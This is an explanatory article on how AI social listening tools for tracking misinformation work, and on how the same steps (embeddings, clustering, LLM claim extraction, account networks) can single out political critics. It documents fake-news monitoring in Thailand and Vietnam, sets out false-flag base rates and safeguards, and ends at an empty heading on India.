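# When AI social listening tools for misinformation become political surveillance

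## How the tools work, and how the same steps can single out critics

Social listening means collecting and analysing public posts across platforms to learn what people are saying about a subject. The US-based National Democratic Institute (NDI) evaluated more than 100 tools and vendors for civic groups and concluded that most of the software is made for brand management. Narrative monitoring is a kind of social listening that groups posts into recurring claims or storylines and tracks how they spread. Its users include people who work against misinformation (false or misleading content) and disinformation (such content spread with intent to deceive).

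These tools are useful. The same rumour comes back in many wordings and languages, and *Claim2Vec* (2026) presents a model that groups the versions so that one fact-check can answer them all. Civic groups that monitor elections or try to prevent violence need findings quickly, as NDI points out, while academic reports often appear well after the vote. In public health, Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, searched 133,813 Reddit posts about cancer for false claims, which can lead patients to delay treatment. Vykhopen, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *Online Density-Based Clustering for Real-Time Narrative Evolution Monitoring*, describe a commercial system from Mantis Analytics and write that both defence agencies and public health authorities rely on such systems.

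Political surveillance means watching people or groups because of their political views, speech or organising. The way social listening tools work allows them to be used for this as well as for tracking misinformation.

### From posts to a written report

A tool first collects posts, either by requesting them through a platform's API, which lets other software use the platform's data, or by scraping them, which means automatically copying them from web pages. Each post becomes a row in a table, with its text, account name, time and number of reposts. The Mantis system, for example, collects about 17,000 documents a day from Ukrainian news portals, Telegram channels and user comments. Access to this data is easily disrupted. RSIS's *Social Listening Tools in Disinformation and Online Harms Analysis* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, describes how new restrictions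 on X's API hampered free tools that investigators had relied on.

Software then turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. *MMMMM* (2026), a study of multilingual misinformation, uses 768 numbers per post. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats two lists *a* and *b* as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

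cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A value near 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. "Fuel will run out by Friday" and "no petrol after Thursday" share no words but should score high. Inman (2025), in *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity*, built a dashboard on this measure. The user supplies a target sentence, and the tool scores each tweet against it and plots the scores over time. Inman's targets were "The 2020 election was stolen" and "Transgender people are harmful to society". The score measures how similar two texts are in meaning, not whether they are true, so "the president should resign" would work equally well as a target.

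Clustering groups the embeddings without a preset list of topics. A common algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense regions and sets scattered posts aside as noise. In a one-day test by Vykhopen and colleagues, it produced 1,063 clusters, and the system classed 118 of them as narratives. Another algorithm, DenStream, produced 303 clusters and 53 narratives from the same day. Human judges accepted 78% of HDBSCAN's narrative clusters and 84% of DenStream's.

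The settings affect the results more than a user can tell from a finished dashboard. In *From Repetition to Recognition*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) ran the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN on a collection of news articles with two main topics, the war in Ukraine and climate change. With the usual minimum cluster size of 25, climate change made up 2.1% of the resulting labels, compared with 27% to 34% with smaller minimums. They also tried a method that links claims in a graph. It kept both topics, but 38% of its labels on that collection were each based on a single claim, which means one writer's remark can appear in a report as a "narrative".

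A cluster shows only the subject of its posts, so identifying the claims in them takes another step. Chausson and Ross (2026), in *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, distinguish a topic ("Covid") from a stance (for or against something) and from a claim, a short sentence that takes a position ("the election was stolen"). They gave a large language model batches of 30 tweets about the 2020 US election and asked it for the claims in each batch, without a list of expected answers. After they merged duplicates and reviewed the results by hand, 594 claims remained. In a hand-checked sample, 88% of the pairings between a tweet and a claim were correct. The model found only 56% of the claims that a human expert had found, even counting partial matches.

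Most of the errors were extrapolations. For example, the model extracted the claim that FIFA is corrupt from a tweet that blamed FIFA for "enabling situations like this". It also sometimes took sarcasm literally and attributed quotations to the person quoting them. Chausson and Ross therefore suggest using the method to find claims, not to measure exactly how common each one is. A few such errors do little harm in a catalogue of 594 claims, but the same error in a file on one person attributes a statement to them that they never made.

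Other labels record stance (whether a post accepts, rejects or questions a claim) and sentiment (whether its tone is positive or negative). Stance matters because people often repeat a rumour to ask about it. Of the 1,730 posts that Pessianzadeh and colleagues treated as cancer misinformation, their model labelled 32% as questioning the claim and 29% as accepting it. Models are weak at identifying stance. The best result in that study was 0.67 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models on whether a reply believes a false claim, challenges it or does neither. The best large language model without task-specific training scored 0.50, against 0.62 for a small model with such training. All the models that *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested on stance also softened strong political judgments towards neutral ones.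 According to RSIS, analysts nonetheless use sentiment tools to judge "en masse" whether users or communities might be spreading hateful or false content.

The next step is to map the accounts behind the posts. The software draws a network in which each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts that repost each other or that post the same link or hashtag close together in time. Chausson and Ross did this before they extracted any claims. Their filtered network held about one million accounts, which a standard algorithm divided into six communities. They identified these from the most-retweeted accounts and the words in users' biographies; three were pro-Trump, pro-Biden and pro-Sanders. They wanted to compare what each group asserts, and their results describe groups. Still, their preparation for this study of public debate included sorting about a million accounts, largely by political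 allegiance.

Investigators also search such networks for coordination, which they treat as a sign of a covert campaign. They assume, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) states, that legitimate users normally show some individuality in what they do online. This assumption can fail during a call to protest, when hundreds of real people can post the same place and time within an hour. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that activists can be both coordinated and authentic, and that researchers have had only limited success in telling harmful coordination from harmless coordination. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) is less cautious and treats a group of accounts sharing the same complex narrative simultaneously on X and TikTok as a strong signal of inauthentic coordination.

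In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) examined 26 known information operations and found that search methods return tightly linked groups of accounts in nearly every setting, even when they miss the operation itself. Their remedy is to test each pair of accounts against a model of how the two would behave independently, but the result depends on the model chosen. One version allows for each account's daily rhythm but not for the rush of reactions to a viral post, so it overstates how synchronized people are when they are only responding to the same news.

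Alerts and written summaries come last. The tool sends an alert when, for example, a cluster grows past a set threshold. In the Mantis system, a language model names and summarises each cluster, and analysts receive charts and reports. *MMMMM* prompts its model for the underlying narrative, not merely the surface topic. An official who reads such a summary sees a sentence about what people believe, produced through several automated steps, rather than what they wrote.

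Language models have reduced the labour this work requires. Inman describes an earlier project in which 112 researchers curated 456 narratives by hand and still had to rely on keyword searches to find the matching tweets. Older classifiers also needed labelled examples for each new topic. A current model can start from a written definition. In tests by Pessianzadeh and colleagues, the best models scored about 0.89 on spotting cancer misinformation from instructions alone, and adding examples barely improved the score. Language is also less of a barrier. Upravitelev and colleagues gave one model articles in Bulgarian, English, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian and received English labels. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) reports that small changes in the wording of a prompt can cause large swings in accuracy on identical claims. Despite this unreliability, an office that could never have hired a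 large research team can now use these models to follow any subject it can describe in a sentence.

### One table, two questions

Suppose that a government raises the price of fuel and a monitoring team collects six posts that morning. The example is invented. After the steps above, the team has this table:

| Time | Account | Text | Extracted claim | Stance on the rise | Fact-check | Reposts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
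| 08:10 | A | "Petrol up 20%. I can't afford the drive to work." | The rise makes commuting unaffordable | Against | None | 40 |
| 09:05 | B | "Stations will be dry by Friday. Fill up now!" | Fuel will run out by Friday | Unclear | Contradicted by stock figures | 900 |
| 09:30 | C | "My cousin at the depot says nothing left after Thursday." | Fuel will run out by Friday | Unclear | Contradicted by stock figures | 350 |
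| 10:15 | D | "Enough. Central Square, Saturday, noon." | People should protest on Saturday | Against | None | 620 |
| 10:22 | E | "Saturday noon, Central Square. Bring your neighbours." | People should protest on Saturday | Against | None | 210 |
| 11:00 | F | "The oil companies pay this government." | Oil companies pay the government | Against | No evidence found | 150 |

An analyst first asks: "Which false claims are spreading?"

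| Claim | Posts | Reposts | First seen | Fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel will run out by Friday | 2 | 1,250 | 09:05 | Contradicted by stock figures |
| Oil companies pay the government | 1 | 150 | 11:00 | No evidence found |

The analyst then asks: "Which accounts started the protest call?"

| Account | First post | Reposts | Linked account |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10:15 | 620 | E, similar wording 7 minutes later |
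| E | 10:22 | 210 | D |

Only the query and the output columns differ. The first query groups the rows by claim and keeps those with an adverse fact-check. The second keeps the protest claim, groups the rows by account and sorts them by time, so it can single out Account D, which has said nothing false. Nobody has to collect more data, train a model or buy another product. The second query is easier because it doesn't use the fact-check column, the only column that requires somebody to establish what is true.

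Deleting the account column would block the second query, but it would also prevent researchers from checking whether a handful of fake accounts started the fuel-shortage rumour. That check requires grouping by account, the same step that exposes an organiser.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Because false posts are usually a small share of all posts, even an accurate tool can flag more posts wrongly than correctly. If 1% of 1,000,000 posts are false, a tool with 95% sensitivity (the share of false posts it flags) would flag 9,500 of them. If it also has 95% specificity (the share of other posts it correctly leaves alone), it would wrongly flag 49,500 posts.

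- Correct flags: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500
- Wrong flags: 990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500
- Share of flags that are right: 9,500 / 59,000 ≈ 16%

With prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the share of flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). If 10% of the posts were false, 68% of the same tool's flags would be correct. If 1% were false, specificity would have to rise to about 99% for half the flags to be correct.

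Measured systems perform both better and worse than these assumptions. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) reports that a model with access to outside documents caught 99.76% of false headlines but correctly cleared only 85.25% of true ones. Applied to the same million posts, those rates would give 9,976 correct flags and about 146,000 wrong ones, so about 6% of flags would be correct. For a different task, detecting faulty citations, *HALLMARK* (2026) calculates that about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 are false alarms when 2% of entries are faulty.

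The cancer study did better, though not as well as its headline accuracy implies. Pessianzadeh and colleagues chose two models that each caught 98% of the misinformation in a test set where 40% of posts were misinformation. On the full collection, one model flagged 2,933 posts and the other flagged 3,680. The researchers kept only the 1,730 posts that both models flagged. They wrote that their work should not serve "censorship or punitive moderation", since a classifier can flag a patient's honest question.

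A larger share of flags can be wrong when a tool looks for a kind of person. Suppose 200 of 1,000,000 accounts belong to protest organisers, and a tool identifies them with the same 95% sensitivity and specificity. It would correctly flag 190 organisers and wrongly flag 49,990 other people, so only about one flag in 264 would be right. A wrong flag wastes a few minutes of a fact-checker's time, but it can lead police to visit someone's home.

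### Disputed labels

All of this assumes that people agree on which posts are false. Fuel stock figures can refute a post that says "fuel will run out by Friday". But "the oil companies pay this government" is part allegation and part insult, and the tool still has to assign it to a category.

Misinformation and disinformation differ by intent, which a post does not show. A third term, malinformation, under the definition Inman adopts, covers information that is based on reality but used to harm a person, organisation or country. An accurate report of a minister's corruption could fit that definition.

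Korenčić, Chulvi and colleagues (2024), in *What Distinguishes Conspiracy from Critical Narratives?*, tried to protect critics from this confusion. They collected 10,000 Telegram messages that opposed mainstream views on COVID-19, half in English and half in Spanish. They classed a message as conspiratorial if, for instance, it blamed a small malevolent group with a hidden plan, and as critical if it questioned vaccines or official policy without alleging such a plan. Three expert linguists labelled each message and discussed disagreements weekly for about five months. The English team agreed less on critical messages, the category that protects dissent, than on conspiratorial ones. Their scores on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, were 0.60 and 0.79 respectively.

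The same project tags the actors mentioned in a message. In critical messages, the tag "Campaigners" marks people who oppose the enforcement of laws or refuse official health instructions, and the English corpus contains 2,577 passages with this tag. The researchers wanted to study conflict between groups, and they disguised the names of private individuals. If a security service ran the same tagger on new posts without disguising names, it would get a list of people whom others describe as resisting the authorities.

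PAN's *Oppositional thinking analysis* (2024), a competition built on this corpus, warns that labelling a merely oppositional message conspiratorial may push people who were only asking questions towards conspiracy communities. In *A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis*, Revilla, Fernández-de-Retana and colleagues (2026) have since reached an F1 score of 0.93 on the English messages. That is a strong result, but it measures agreement with the annotators' majority vote. A classifier trained on a broader definition could score just as well and flag different people.

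Broader definitions are easy to find. Campana Piva, Ashraf and colleagues (2026), in *Conspiracy Frame*, define conspiracy theories as "anti-authoritarian narratives that lead to social conflict", which many protest movements would fit. *ACTI at EVALITA 2023* (2023), an earlier competition, allowed a text to count as conspiratorial if it undermined commonly accepted views on societal issues. Upravitelev and colleagues, working from a set of social media advertisements about climate policy, propose a new category of disinformation narrative for arguments against state regulation and in favour of free markets. Such arguments may well serve a climate obstruction campaign, and the researchers present their labels as candidates for expert review, but outside that setting the category describes an ordinary political opinion. *Belief Is All You Need* (2025), a study of Telegram groups in Singapore,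 acknowledges that calling health concerns conspiratorial "risks pathologizing legitimate grievances" and that the boundary depends on context.

Whoever sets the definition therefore determines much of what the tool finds. Revilla and colleagues add that if there is no way to see why a classifier flagged a message, there is no basis for appeal, audit or oversight.

### Safeguards and levels of evidence

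Access control means rules and technical limits on who may use a tool and which functions they may use. Inman's dashboard has a simple form of access control, in which people must explain their purpose and get the author's permission before they can use the tool. In the fuel example, access control could let most users group posts by claim but let only a few group them by account.

Auditing means recording what users do with a tool and having someone who has the power to act on it review that record. A log would show that an analyst asked who started the call to protest, but it would change nothing unless a reviewer read it and could stop the work.

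Under purpose limitation, anyone who obtains data or a tool for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. This would bar a team whose stated purpose was to correct false rumours from running the second query. But the rule depends on how content is labelled, so a ministry that classes the protest call as disinformation can argue that its purpose never changed.

These legal and technical safeguards all need an enforcer. Where the rule of law is weak, courts, regulators and the press cannot reliably stop or punish unlawful acts by the state. The office that breaks a rule may also control the person who reviews the log, and the software's maker may be the only outsider with any leverage. The maker's leverage depends on how it releases the tool. If the tool is hosted, meaning it runs on the maker's own servers, the maker can see how customers use it and cut them off. The maker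 can do neither with an open-weight model, which is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's knowledge.

Allegations about such software range from a sales brochure to a court file. Four levels of evidence keep them apart:

| Level | What the evidence establishes | Typical proof |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised | The maker says that the tool can do something | Brochure, website, sales presentation |
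| Bought | A customer acquired the tool | Contract, tender, payment record |
| Operated | Someone ran the tool on real posts or accounts | Usage log, official statement, leaked output |
| Used against a person | The tool's output contributed to action against an identifiable person | Court file, case record, official's testimony |

Proving one level does not prove the next. A contract shows that a customer acquired a tool, but the customer may never have used it. The last level is the hardest to prove, because a charge sheet can quote a post without naming the software that led an officer to it.

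## Thailand and Vietnam: official fake-news monitoring

Thailand and Vietnam both run social listening software in the name of fighting fake news, and both punish people for their posts. Officials in each country openly describe the monitoring and publicise many of the punishments. They rarely explain how they found a particular post, so it is hard to tell whether the software led them to anyone they punished.

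### Thailand's Anti-Fake News Center

Thailand's Ministry of Digital Economy and Society opened its Anti-Fake News Center in Bangkok on 1 November 2019. *Thailand Opens Anti-Fake News Center amid Criticism from Rights Groups* (Watcharasakwet and Phaicharoen, 2019) describes a room set up like a television newsroom, with large screens showing pie charts of trending hashtags. Almost 40 staff monitored YouTube, Twitter and other platforms for posts about disasters, the economy, health, morality and national security. The state-owned company CAT Telecom handled the technical side, and the national police's Cyber Task Force had a desk in the centre for logging complaints.

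The centre monitors platforms for suspect content, alerts the ministry, has the claim verified and publishes a clarification (Tortermvasana, 2022, *Fake news crackdown sees cases top 16,000*). In 2022, it relied on a network of 358 state agencies, including the health ministry and the police, for verification. Separately, the centre forwards material that appears to break the Computer Crime Act to the police's Technology Crime Suppression Division, which can lead to punishment.

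The centre's remit has included government policy from the start. By July 2022, 46% of its cases concerned state policies and 49% concerned health. VietnamPlus' *Thailand to use AI to prevent fake news* lists the five categories in use in early 2025. One combines government policies with national security, and the others cover the economy, natural disasters, online crime and the sale of illegal goods or services.

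The ministry refers to the software only as "social listening". The software collects posts and flags some for checking, but officials still decide which claims are false. The ministry's permanent secretary still described AI verification as a future plan in February 2026, according to Thairath Online's *DE Ministry Reports Over 864 Million Fake News Alerts* (2026).

### What the centre's counts show

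Between November 2019 and July 2025 the centre processed more than 1.18 billion messages and flagged nearly 2.3 million, according to *DES Ministry to escalate measures to counter fake news through AFNC* (2025). It examined 41,882 cases. The ministry's breakdown covers about half of them:

| Result | Cases | Share of the 21,622 results |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 8,577 | 40% |
| False | 7,714 | 36% |
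| Not enough information | 2,875 | 13% |
| Misleading | 2,456 | 11% |

Accurate claims therefore outnumbered false ones, even after software and staff had narrowed a billion messages to a few tens of thousands of cases. A flag alone is a poor reason to suspect anyone, though checking accurate claims can still be useful because people may want to know that an alarming story is true.

The ministry also publishes counts for single days and weeks. The counts below come from The Nation's *DES clarifies fake news on Thailand-Cambodia border* (2025) and *Fake news on 'Thailand violating ceasefire' sparks public confusion* (2025), and from Khaosod English's *DE warns of fake PEA LINE registration channel scam* (2026) and *DE Warns of Fake "Anti-Electronic Fraud Center" Facebook Page* (2026).

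| Period | Messages | Flagged for checking | Share flagged | Issues to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–19 June 2025 | 849,898 | 509 | 0.06% | 149 |
| 29 August–4 September 2025 | 1.20 million | 712 | 0.06% | 166 |
| 9 June 2026 | 130,438 | 2,772 | 2.1% | 20 |
| 2 August 2026 | 109,956 | 12,543 | 11.4% | 24 |

In the two weeks from 2025, the centre flagged roughly 70 to 100 messages a day. On the two days from 2026 it flagged thousands, although it screened a similar or lower number of messages per day. The number of issues for verification stayed at 20 to 24 a day. The centre may have loosened its software's settings, or it may now count every copy of a rumour as a separate flag. The ministry's August 2026 release does not explain its figure of 12,543 flags in one day. Social listening produced 12,542 of them, and the public contributed only one, through the messaging app LINE.

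The same release is fairly typical of the centre's output. Its lead item was a real scam, a Facebook page that posed as an immigration office and offered to help fraud victims recover their money. The centre also rated as fake a claim that the fisheries department's 2027 budget had no money for dealing with the blackchin tilapia. It rated as misleading a claim that the government would start dissolving agencies in September.

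The last two are claims about the government, and the centre asks "relevant agencies" whether they are true. ISEAS (2022), a research institute in Singapore, objects that the centre often cites official sources as the truth when they offer only an official interpretation of political events. A claim about a budget line is easy to check, but if the claim is that a policy has failed, the agency that runs the policy would be judging its own critics.

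### The minister's denial and the 2025 expansion

When the centre opened, the digital economy minister, Buddhipongse Punnakanta, said that it was "not intended to be a tool to support the government or any individual". He said its job was to reduce fake news and teach people to be careful about what they share. But tracking people down was part of the plan before the centre opened. In an earlier interview with The Straits Times, reprinted in Eleven Media's *Thailand to open anti-fake news centre by Nov 1*, he had said that staff lent by civil society and companies would not be tracking down individuals because "it's for state officials to do so".

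Rights groups did not accept the assurance. Sunai Phasuk of Human Rights Watch told Watcharasakwet and Phaicharoen that the centre was "yet another censorship tool" and compared it to Orwell's Ministry of Truth. Emilie Pradichit, director of the Thai digital rights group Manushya Foundation, said in Arab News' *Thailand unveils 'anti-fake news' centre to police the internet* that the centre would let the government be the "sole arbiter of truth". *Digital Rights in Thailand* (2021), a later submission to the United Nations by Manushya Foundation, Access Now and Article 19, objected to the centre's broad mandate, which covered news that "creates disharmony in society" or destroys the country's image. It also cited reports that the centre would send the police the 10 to 20 most shared items for investigation. That would select posts by popularity, before anyone had found them to be false.

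The government has since moved the centre closer to the security agencies. In August 2025, after a brief armed conflict with Cambodia in July, digital economy minister Prasert Jantararuangtong announced round-the-clock monitoring and close work with the National Security Council, the Royal Thai Police, the Public Relations Department and the interior and foreign ministries. The Nation's *DES seeks help from social media platforms to counter fake news* (2025) reports that officials would have three hours to decide whether a doubtful story was real. The government also assigned the police, the justice ministry and the attorney general's office to consider charges against people who spread fake news. Border tensions do produce dangerous rumours, such as the false report that the Thai parliament had voted to declare war. But the centre originally promised to correct stories, and its published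 plan now includes prosecution.

### From a flagged post to a Thai court

Section 14 of Thailand's Computer Crime Act makes it an offence to post certain kinds of false information online, including information likely to cause public panic. It is also an offence to post content that threatens national security or to forward prohibited material. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a 100,000 baht fine, and a court can impose either one alone.

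A post about the monarchy carries a greater risk. Section 112 of the Criminal Code, the lèse-majesté law, punishes anyone who "defames, insults or threatens" the king, the queen, the heir or the regent with 3 to 15 years in prison for each count. According to the Manushya Foundation, the law does not clearly define an insult, and anyone can file a complaint. Because the offence depends on insult, a fact-check offers little protection, and a team monitoring for such posts would not need to establish whether they were true.

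The closest known link between the centre and a punished person dates from January 2020. Khaosod English's *Two Arrested For Spreading Coronavirus Fake News* (2020) quotes the minister as saying that the centre worked with police to arrest a woman who had posted that a coronavirus patient had died in Pattaya. Police also arrested a man who had presented a video of a person collapsing as a coronavirus case. According to The Nation's *Two charged for spreading fake coronavirus news* (2020), police identified 15 sources of fake news and concluded that six had broken the law. They charged two and let the other four go with a warning because they found no intent to cause harm.

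This shows that the centre took part in an arrest, but not that the software found the posts. The centre had also received 7,587 complaints about the virus in less than a week, and any of these could have led officials to the woman's Facebook page.

In The Phuket News' *Complaints of fake news reports spiral upwards* (2021), the centre's director reports that the ministry and the police took action against 158 people in one budget year, with 59 convictions, and 135 in another, with 57. The article contradicts itself on which year is which. Together, that makes 116 convictions among 293 people. The totals do not separate people the software flagged from people somebody reported.

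Some well-known Thai cases have no visible connection to the centre. In March 2020 the graffiti artist Danai Usama posted that he had encountered no Covid-19 screening at Bangkok's main airport. Police arrested him a week later. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported the arrest when it called for an end to prosecutions under "anti-fake news" laws, but the complaint came from the airport's operator. According to Prachatai English (2021), the Criminal Court dismissed the charge after 20 months. Security footage showed him walking past the screening point, apparently without noticing the equipment, so he had honestly described what he saw.

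The ministry itself has pursued opposition politicians. In January 2021 it filed a complaint under both laws against Thanathorn Juangroongruangkit, an opposition leader, after he questioned the government's vaccine policy in a live broadcast. The Manushya Foundation reported that a court rejected the ministry's request to block the video and that the Criminal Court later dismissed the charges. The ministry also filed a complaint against Pannika Wanich, another opposition figure, over posts from 2013 and 2014. Bangkok Post's *Pannika acquitted over decade-old Facebook posts* (2023) reports that she was also cleared in court. Thanathorn's broadcast was popular enough for officials to notice without any software. Pannika's posts were years old, which suggests that somebody searched for them or reported them, but the public record does not show who or how.

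According to CIVICUS Monitor, another court sentenced Chonthicha Jangrew, an opposition member of parliament, to four years in prison in September 2025, later reduced to two years and eight months, for a social media post that discussed royal spending. The charges combined Section 112 with the Computer Crime Act. Again, no public evidence links the case to a flag from the centre.

Thai security agencies have other ways of finding critics. Since 2020, one campaign has published protesters' personal details and urged followers to report them. Citizen Lab's *JUICYJAM* (2025) attributes the campaign to the police or the armed forces. Some of the material came from Facebook posts that only the target's friends could see. Software that collects public posts could not have found these, so the operators must have had access to an account or a device, or help from one of the friends. A prosecution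 that follows an online post is therefore weak evidence that social listening was involved.

The most direct statement of intent comes from the Department of Special Investigation (DSI), part of the justice ministry, which describes a research project to monitor messages and keywords on social networks with AI. The targets include suspicious investment offers and "social activities worth watching", and the department planned to use the results in its case files. Its fake-news unit, set up in 2021, was ordered to coordinate with the Anti-Fake News Center. If the system worked as described, a flag would go straight into a criminal investigation. The description shows the system's design and purpose, but doesn't identify any case in which it was used.

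Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act offers little protection against political surveillance because it exempts work that the authorities do for state security or public safety. In *In Thailand, AI is a tool for surveillance and stifling dissent*, Linis-Dinco calls this exemption "a free pass to unchecked surveillance". That is an advocate's wording, but the exemption does weaken purpose limitation in cases where a monitoring team might want to switch from tracking scams to tracking protesters.

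### Vietnam's monitoring systems

Vietnamese officials have been more open about looking for opponents. Ho Chi Minh City launched SocialBeat, an AI social listening system, in February 2024. Fulcrum's *Vietnam's Social Listening Programme* reports that the city planned to follow public opinion across more than 20 million accounts, about twice the city's population, and that the software can process billions of pieces of information a day. The head of the city's information department said the aim was "better policies to better serve the people". Local officials also wanted to stop "toxic information and fake news".

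Other official statements describe uses beyond correcting rumours. *An analysis of Decree 147 on social media* (Altman-Lupu and Swanton, 2025), a study for the human rights group Project88, cites a city official who said that SocialBeat helps to identify "hostile forces" who use social networks to incite protests against the government. The government of Bac Kan, a northern province, stated that it uses the system to observe associations, groups and individuals, in order to identify users who post hostile information and have the posts "dealt with". Singling out critics is therefore an official use of the software in Bac Kan.

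Altman-Lupu and Swanton also report that local governments have adopted two similar systems, VnSocial and Reputa. Viettel, a telecommunications group owned by the defence ministry, makes Reputa. The limited public evidence suggests that local authorities have used Reputa to follow sensitive topics and receive warnings, but it does not show whether they have used it to identify anyone.

QTSC, the company behind a city-backed software park in Ho Chi Minh City, offers government agencies a fourth system, a "comprehensive online information monitoring system" that covers Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, news sites and forums. Clients choose topics by combining keywords, and the system sends alerts by email, text message or the Vietnamese app Zalo when it detects an unusual trend. QTSC advertises monitoring "down to the ward and commune levels", the lowest tier of local government. At that scale, a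 few people may write most of the posts about a local dispute, so a report on neighbourhood opinion can come close to identifying them. QTSC says that it has deployed the system but names no customer, and its sales page is evidence only that the system is advertised.

Officials do not always make good use of such software. The northern province of Quang Ninh gathered social listening data from 2016 to 2022 but, according to Fulcrum, failed to use it to improve health care, construction management or schools, although these services scored badly year after year. Nguyen Thanh Giang, writing in Fulcrum, asks whether Ho Chi Minh City's programme is a new Big Brother or another waste of public money. Self-censorship and trolling could also distort what the software measures.

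The best-documented search for critics in Vietnam took place in Phu Tho province. In June 2024 the authorities there announced that a Facebook group of supporters of the lawyer Nguyen Van Dai had shared "reactionary" content. Police went through the profiles of its 13,328 members and found 20 who lived in the province. They then visited these people at home and demanded that they leave the group and promise not to join similar ones. Social listening software could shorten such a search considerably, but the police are not known to have used any.

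### Fines and the 2026 Cybersecurity Law

Vietnamese law has no official definition of misinformation. *Election Misinformation in Vietnam* (Tong, 2024) explains that the law instead lists "prohibited acts", meaning content that people may not publish or spread, and sets no measurable line between an administrative offence and a crime. Tong warns against concluding too quickly that fake-news policy is a pretext for censorship, and traces the government's view of false information to wars fought to defend the country's sovereignty and ideology and to its position between larger powers. This history may explain officials' motives, but it does not narrow their powers. Tong also finds that most of what counts as election misinformation in Vietnam is anti-government content.

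Vietnam's Decree 147, in force since 25 December 2024, makes it easier to identify who wrote a post. Users must verify their accounts with a phone number or identity document before they can post, comment or livestream, and platforms must give this information to the authorities on request. Platforms must also provide tools for searching their content and remove illegal content within 24 hours of an official request. They must stop users from posting "reports, investigations, [and] press interviews", which rules out most citizen journalism. Under the decree, the information and public security ministries will also deploy their own monitoring systems, which it does not describe.

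Vietnam's new Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 July 2026. *Vietnam Tightens Online Speech Controls as Cyber Law Takes Effect* (Alam, 2026) reports that it adds several offences, such as urging a boycott that damages a business, "causing division among the people" and obstructing the policy of international solidarity. Fines now reach 50 million dong (about $1,900), and the authorities can have accounts suspended. Platforms have 24 hours to remove content, or six in urgent cases. The law also specifies which data foreign companies must store in Vietnam, including account names and IP addresses. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, is in charge of the law.

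Alam describes a case from June 2026, shortly before the law took effect. During a record heatwave, pictures spread online suggesting that rice drying in the sun had burst into popcorn. The ministry then announced on its Facebook page that it had fined the person behind the pictures 7.5 million dong ($285) for spreading false information. In the announcement, the ministry did not say how the police had found this person. A monitoring system may have flagged the pictures, but they had gone viral, so an officer could also have seen them on an ordinary phone and obtained a name from the platform through the verification rules in Decree 147.

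The ministry publicises such fines as a warning, often with the person's initials, home area and a photograph with the face obscured. Other people have been fined for sharing a ghost story, insulting the police or posting a meme about a biofuel that the government has made compulsory. The ministry's press arm says citizens keep the right to express their opinions. In March 2026, a pro-Palestinian account announced that it would delete its boycott posts before the law took effect. But when images of forest clearance for a property development spread in July, many users called for a boycott of the developer, and by mid-August no fines had been publicly reported.

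None of the available accounts of the more serious cases connects an alert from SocialBeat, Reputa or another system to the person punished. In October 2024 a court sentenced the blogger Duong Van Thai, whose articles and videos had accused officials of corruption, to 12 years in prison. In June 2024 Hanoi police questioned the journalist Doan Bao Chau for nearly ten hours about interviews he had posted, and accused him of spreading misinformation in five videos. Altman-Lupu and Swanton report that arrests over online activity rose from 48% of political arrests in 2019 to more than 80% in 2022, and that most of those arrested for online speech now have no known history of activism. Automated monitoring could produce this pattern, since it would pick up people the police had never heard of, but so could public denunciations or more people talking about politics on Facebook.

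| System | Highest level of evidence | Link to a punished person |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Fake News Center, Thailand | Operated (the ministry's own counts) | The centre helped with arrests in 2020; whether its software flagged the posts is unknown |
| SocialBeat, Vietnam | Operated (statements by two local governments) | None known |
| Reputa, Vietnam | Operated (reported by Altman-Lupu and Swanton) | None known |
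| QTSC's system, Vietnam | Advertised | None known |

### When the police also decide what is false

In Thailand, a case passes through several institutions, and any of them can stop it. The centre flags a post, another agency rates the claim, the police investigate, a prosecutor decides whether to charge and a court rules. The police let four people go with a warning in January 2020, and courts rejected the charges against Danai, Pannika and Thanathorn. The court also dismissed the ministry's request to block Thanathorn's video and told the ministry that it could no longer obtain such orders without the other side present.

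These checks are weaker than they look. Danai spent 20 months under a charge for an honest post, which is a punishment in itself, and a court convicted Chonthicha in 2025 despite the acquittals. The police have had a desk in the centre since it opened. Since August 2025, the meeting that organises fact-checking has also been used to assign the job of considering charges.

In Vietnam, the Ministry of Public Security can do most of this alone. It administers the law that prohibits false information, commands the police who investigate, can demand a user's identity from the platform, and imposes and announces the fine. Because the fine is an administrative penalty, the ministry does not first have to persuade a judge that the post was false or harmful. The head of an internet freedom team at the free-speech group Article 19 told Alam that fines may be easier to scale up than prosecutions and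 still frighten people into silence. The popcorn pictures led to a $285 fine, although they would have made a weak criminal case.

Combining monitoring and punishment in one ministry also removes evidence, because an alert can pass between offices without any outsider learning that it existed. In Thailand, a referral from the centre to the police can leave a document that a defence lawyer might ask to see. The lack of a proven link is therefore less reassuring in Vietnam than in Thailand.

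A monitoring system's stated purpose also affects what safeguards can do. An auditor of the Thai software could at least ask why a team set up to correct rumours had searched for a politician's old posts. In Bac Kan, an auditor would find officials using SocialBeat to identify hostile users, but a purpose limitation rule would not forbid this because the province had said they would use it that way.

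## India: state governments buy AI to find fake news

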